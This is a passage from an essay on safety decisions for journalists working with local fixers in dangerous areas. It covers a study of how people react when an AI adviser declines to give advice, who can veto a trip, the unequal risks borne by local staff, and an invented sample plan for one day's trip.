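An AI system could also decline to advise when it knows too little. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, tested how people react to this. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions. For about half the participants, the AI withheld advice on two of the decisions and displayed "No advice available". Everyone got advice on the last two decisions, and the researchers measured how often people accepted it.

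Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, acceptance rose from 38.2% with an AI that always advised to 53.3% with one that sometimes declined to advise. Among the rest, it fell from 73.4% to 68.1%, which could be due to chance. A newcomer to a country is more like the second group, so she may be no more willing, and perhaps slightly less willing, to listen to an adviser that sometimes declines than to one that always advises.

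The AI declined at random and its advice was always sound, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a system declines because it lacks the knowledge to give sound advice. Declining for that reason could help a traveller a great deal, provided she understands why it declined. The fixer described earlier was certain about 400 trips, of which 1% ended badly, and only fairly sure about another 280, of which 13% did. A chatbot with the same judgement could reassure her about the 400 and decline to advise on the 280. If she took "No advice available" to mean that nothing was wrong, she would go on the more dangerous trips. An answer such as "I have found no report about this road since March" would be much harder to misread.

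### Who decides when the fixer and the journalist disagree

Nicole Schilit of the Committee to Protect Journalists told GroundTruth's newsletter for early-career journalists that if a fixer thinks it is time to turn back, "you should listen to them". Her advice follows from the difference between warnings and reassurances. The correspondent and the fixer should each be able to stop a trip, but not to make the other go.

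Andalusia Soloff, a co-founder of the journalists' network Frontline Freelance Mexico, says in GIJN's *Fixer or Collaborator?* that some clients have overruled a fixer because they saw children playing in the street. Children outdoors are some evidence that residents don't expect shooting. But the fixer can see the children too, and he may know that they play there every day, or that the danger is to foreigners. A client who disagrees with him should ask herself whether she has noticed anything he hasn't.

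A fixer might veto a trip because he is tired or too nervous, so his veto should apply only to that day's trip, not end the assignment. The correspondent can use the evening to find out whether he was right, and in most cases she will have lost only one story to the delay.

The network's guide recommends crediting and paying a local reporter as a producer if he carries out a risk assessment. This is fairer, and it means he is paid for his judgement even if he concludes that nobody should go.

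### Who pays when deference fails

In 2015 Turkish authorities arrested two VICE journalists and the Iraqi journalist working as their fixer. The two were soon free, but their colleague spent more than four months in prison, according to GroundTruth. He was a foreigner in Turkey too, so a foreign passport wasn't enough to protect him. The case shows how differently the same arrest can end for members of one team, though it doesn't show that anyone followed bad advice.

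Deaths are also unequal between local and foreign journalists. Grant, using CPJ's figures, counts at least 289 journalists killed while covering war and conflict between 2009 and 2019, 84% of them local. Many of the local journalists were reporting for their own country's media, so this isn't a count of fixers.

ACOS Alliance's *The Freelance Journalist Safety Principles* applies to fixers as well as reporters. Under these principles, news organisations should take comparable responsibility for local journalists and staff after a kidnapping or injury. But the responsibility is a moral one, and it applies only if the journalist followed the organisation's rules. Fewer than 10% of Grant's respondents said their organisation required safety training for fixers, compared with 88% for full-time staff, so a fixer could lose support for breaking a rule that nobody had taught him.

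A written contract helps a fixer only if he can enforce it. Dogbevi, the Ghanaian fixer, asked GIJN how an African fixer could enforce an agreement against a journalist who lives in Europe, especially if the contract requires disputes to go to European courts. Tromp recommends agreeing an exit plan for the fixer before work starts, in case the story puts him in danger after publication. Money for a lawyer is more useful if the fixer has it before the journalist flies home.

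An AI adviser can't be imprisoned, so the people who took the trip suffer the physical harm from its mistakes. Grant says news organisations have a legal duty of care to staff on assignment, and warns that the manager who approved the trip could be prosecuted or sued for failing in it. Consulting a chatbot is unlikely to remove that duty, since the manager still made the decision.

A tourist or an unsponsored freelancer has no such manager. She might sue the chatbot's developer, but she would probably have to show that the answer was faulty and that she went because of it, which is hard to prove if she also asked a fixer. The fixer might have an even weaker claim if he is hurt on a trip that his client chose on a chatbot's advice, because he may never have seen the answer.

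A chatbot can't be held responsible for the outcome of a trip, so it should not have the authority to approve one. It can still give a reason to stop, as long as the reason is specific enough to check.

### One day's trip: an illustration

The following plan is invented, and nobody has tested it as a whole. A correspondent wants to spend a morning in a market town 40 kilometres away, with a fixer, a driver and a chatbot that can search the web.

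1. **4 p.m. the day before.** She writes down what she thinks the main danger is, and why. She then asks the chatbot what attacks the district has had in the past year and what the best case is against going. She opens the pages it cites and notes their dates.
2. **5 p.m.** She asks the fixer for his view before telling him hers or the chatbot's. He says whom he phoned, when that person last used the road, and how the danger to him differs from the danger to her. She promises to pay him and the driver for the day whether or not they go.
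3. **6 p.m.** She phones a nurse at the town's hospital, whose name she got from an aid agency and not from the fixer. If the nurse and the fixer disagree about the danger, or neither has news from the past two days, she postpones the trip.
4. **7 p.m.** The three travellers agree to stay at most 45 minutes in the market and to start back by noon. They won't accept a new driver or meeting place without phoning her editor. Any of them can turn the car round without giving a reason. They choose the hospital as a shelter in case the road out becomes more dangerous than the town.
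5. **7:30 a.m.** The fixer phones the town again. A new warning about the road or the market cancels the trip, and no reassurance from the chatbot can restore it that morning.
6. **On the road.** She messages her editor on leaving, before and after the checkpoint, on arrival and every half hour in town. The editor starts phoning 15 minutes after a missed message at the checkpoint, and 30 minutes after one anywhere else. The editor has the nurse's number as well as the fixer's.
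7. **In the market.** If the fixer or the driver says to leave, they leave, and she asks why once the car is moving. Nobody consults the chatbot about whether to stay.
8. **That evening.** They compare what each adviser predicted with what they saw, and note anything the chatbot got wrong. She agrees a date to phone the fixer after the story appears, and the outlet sends him the money it promised for a lawyer.

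The plan takes most of an afternoon, and following it will mean cancelling some trips that would have gone well. In a district where few trips end badly, she could drop the call to the nurse and keep the time limit, the vetoes and a few check-ins.
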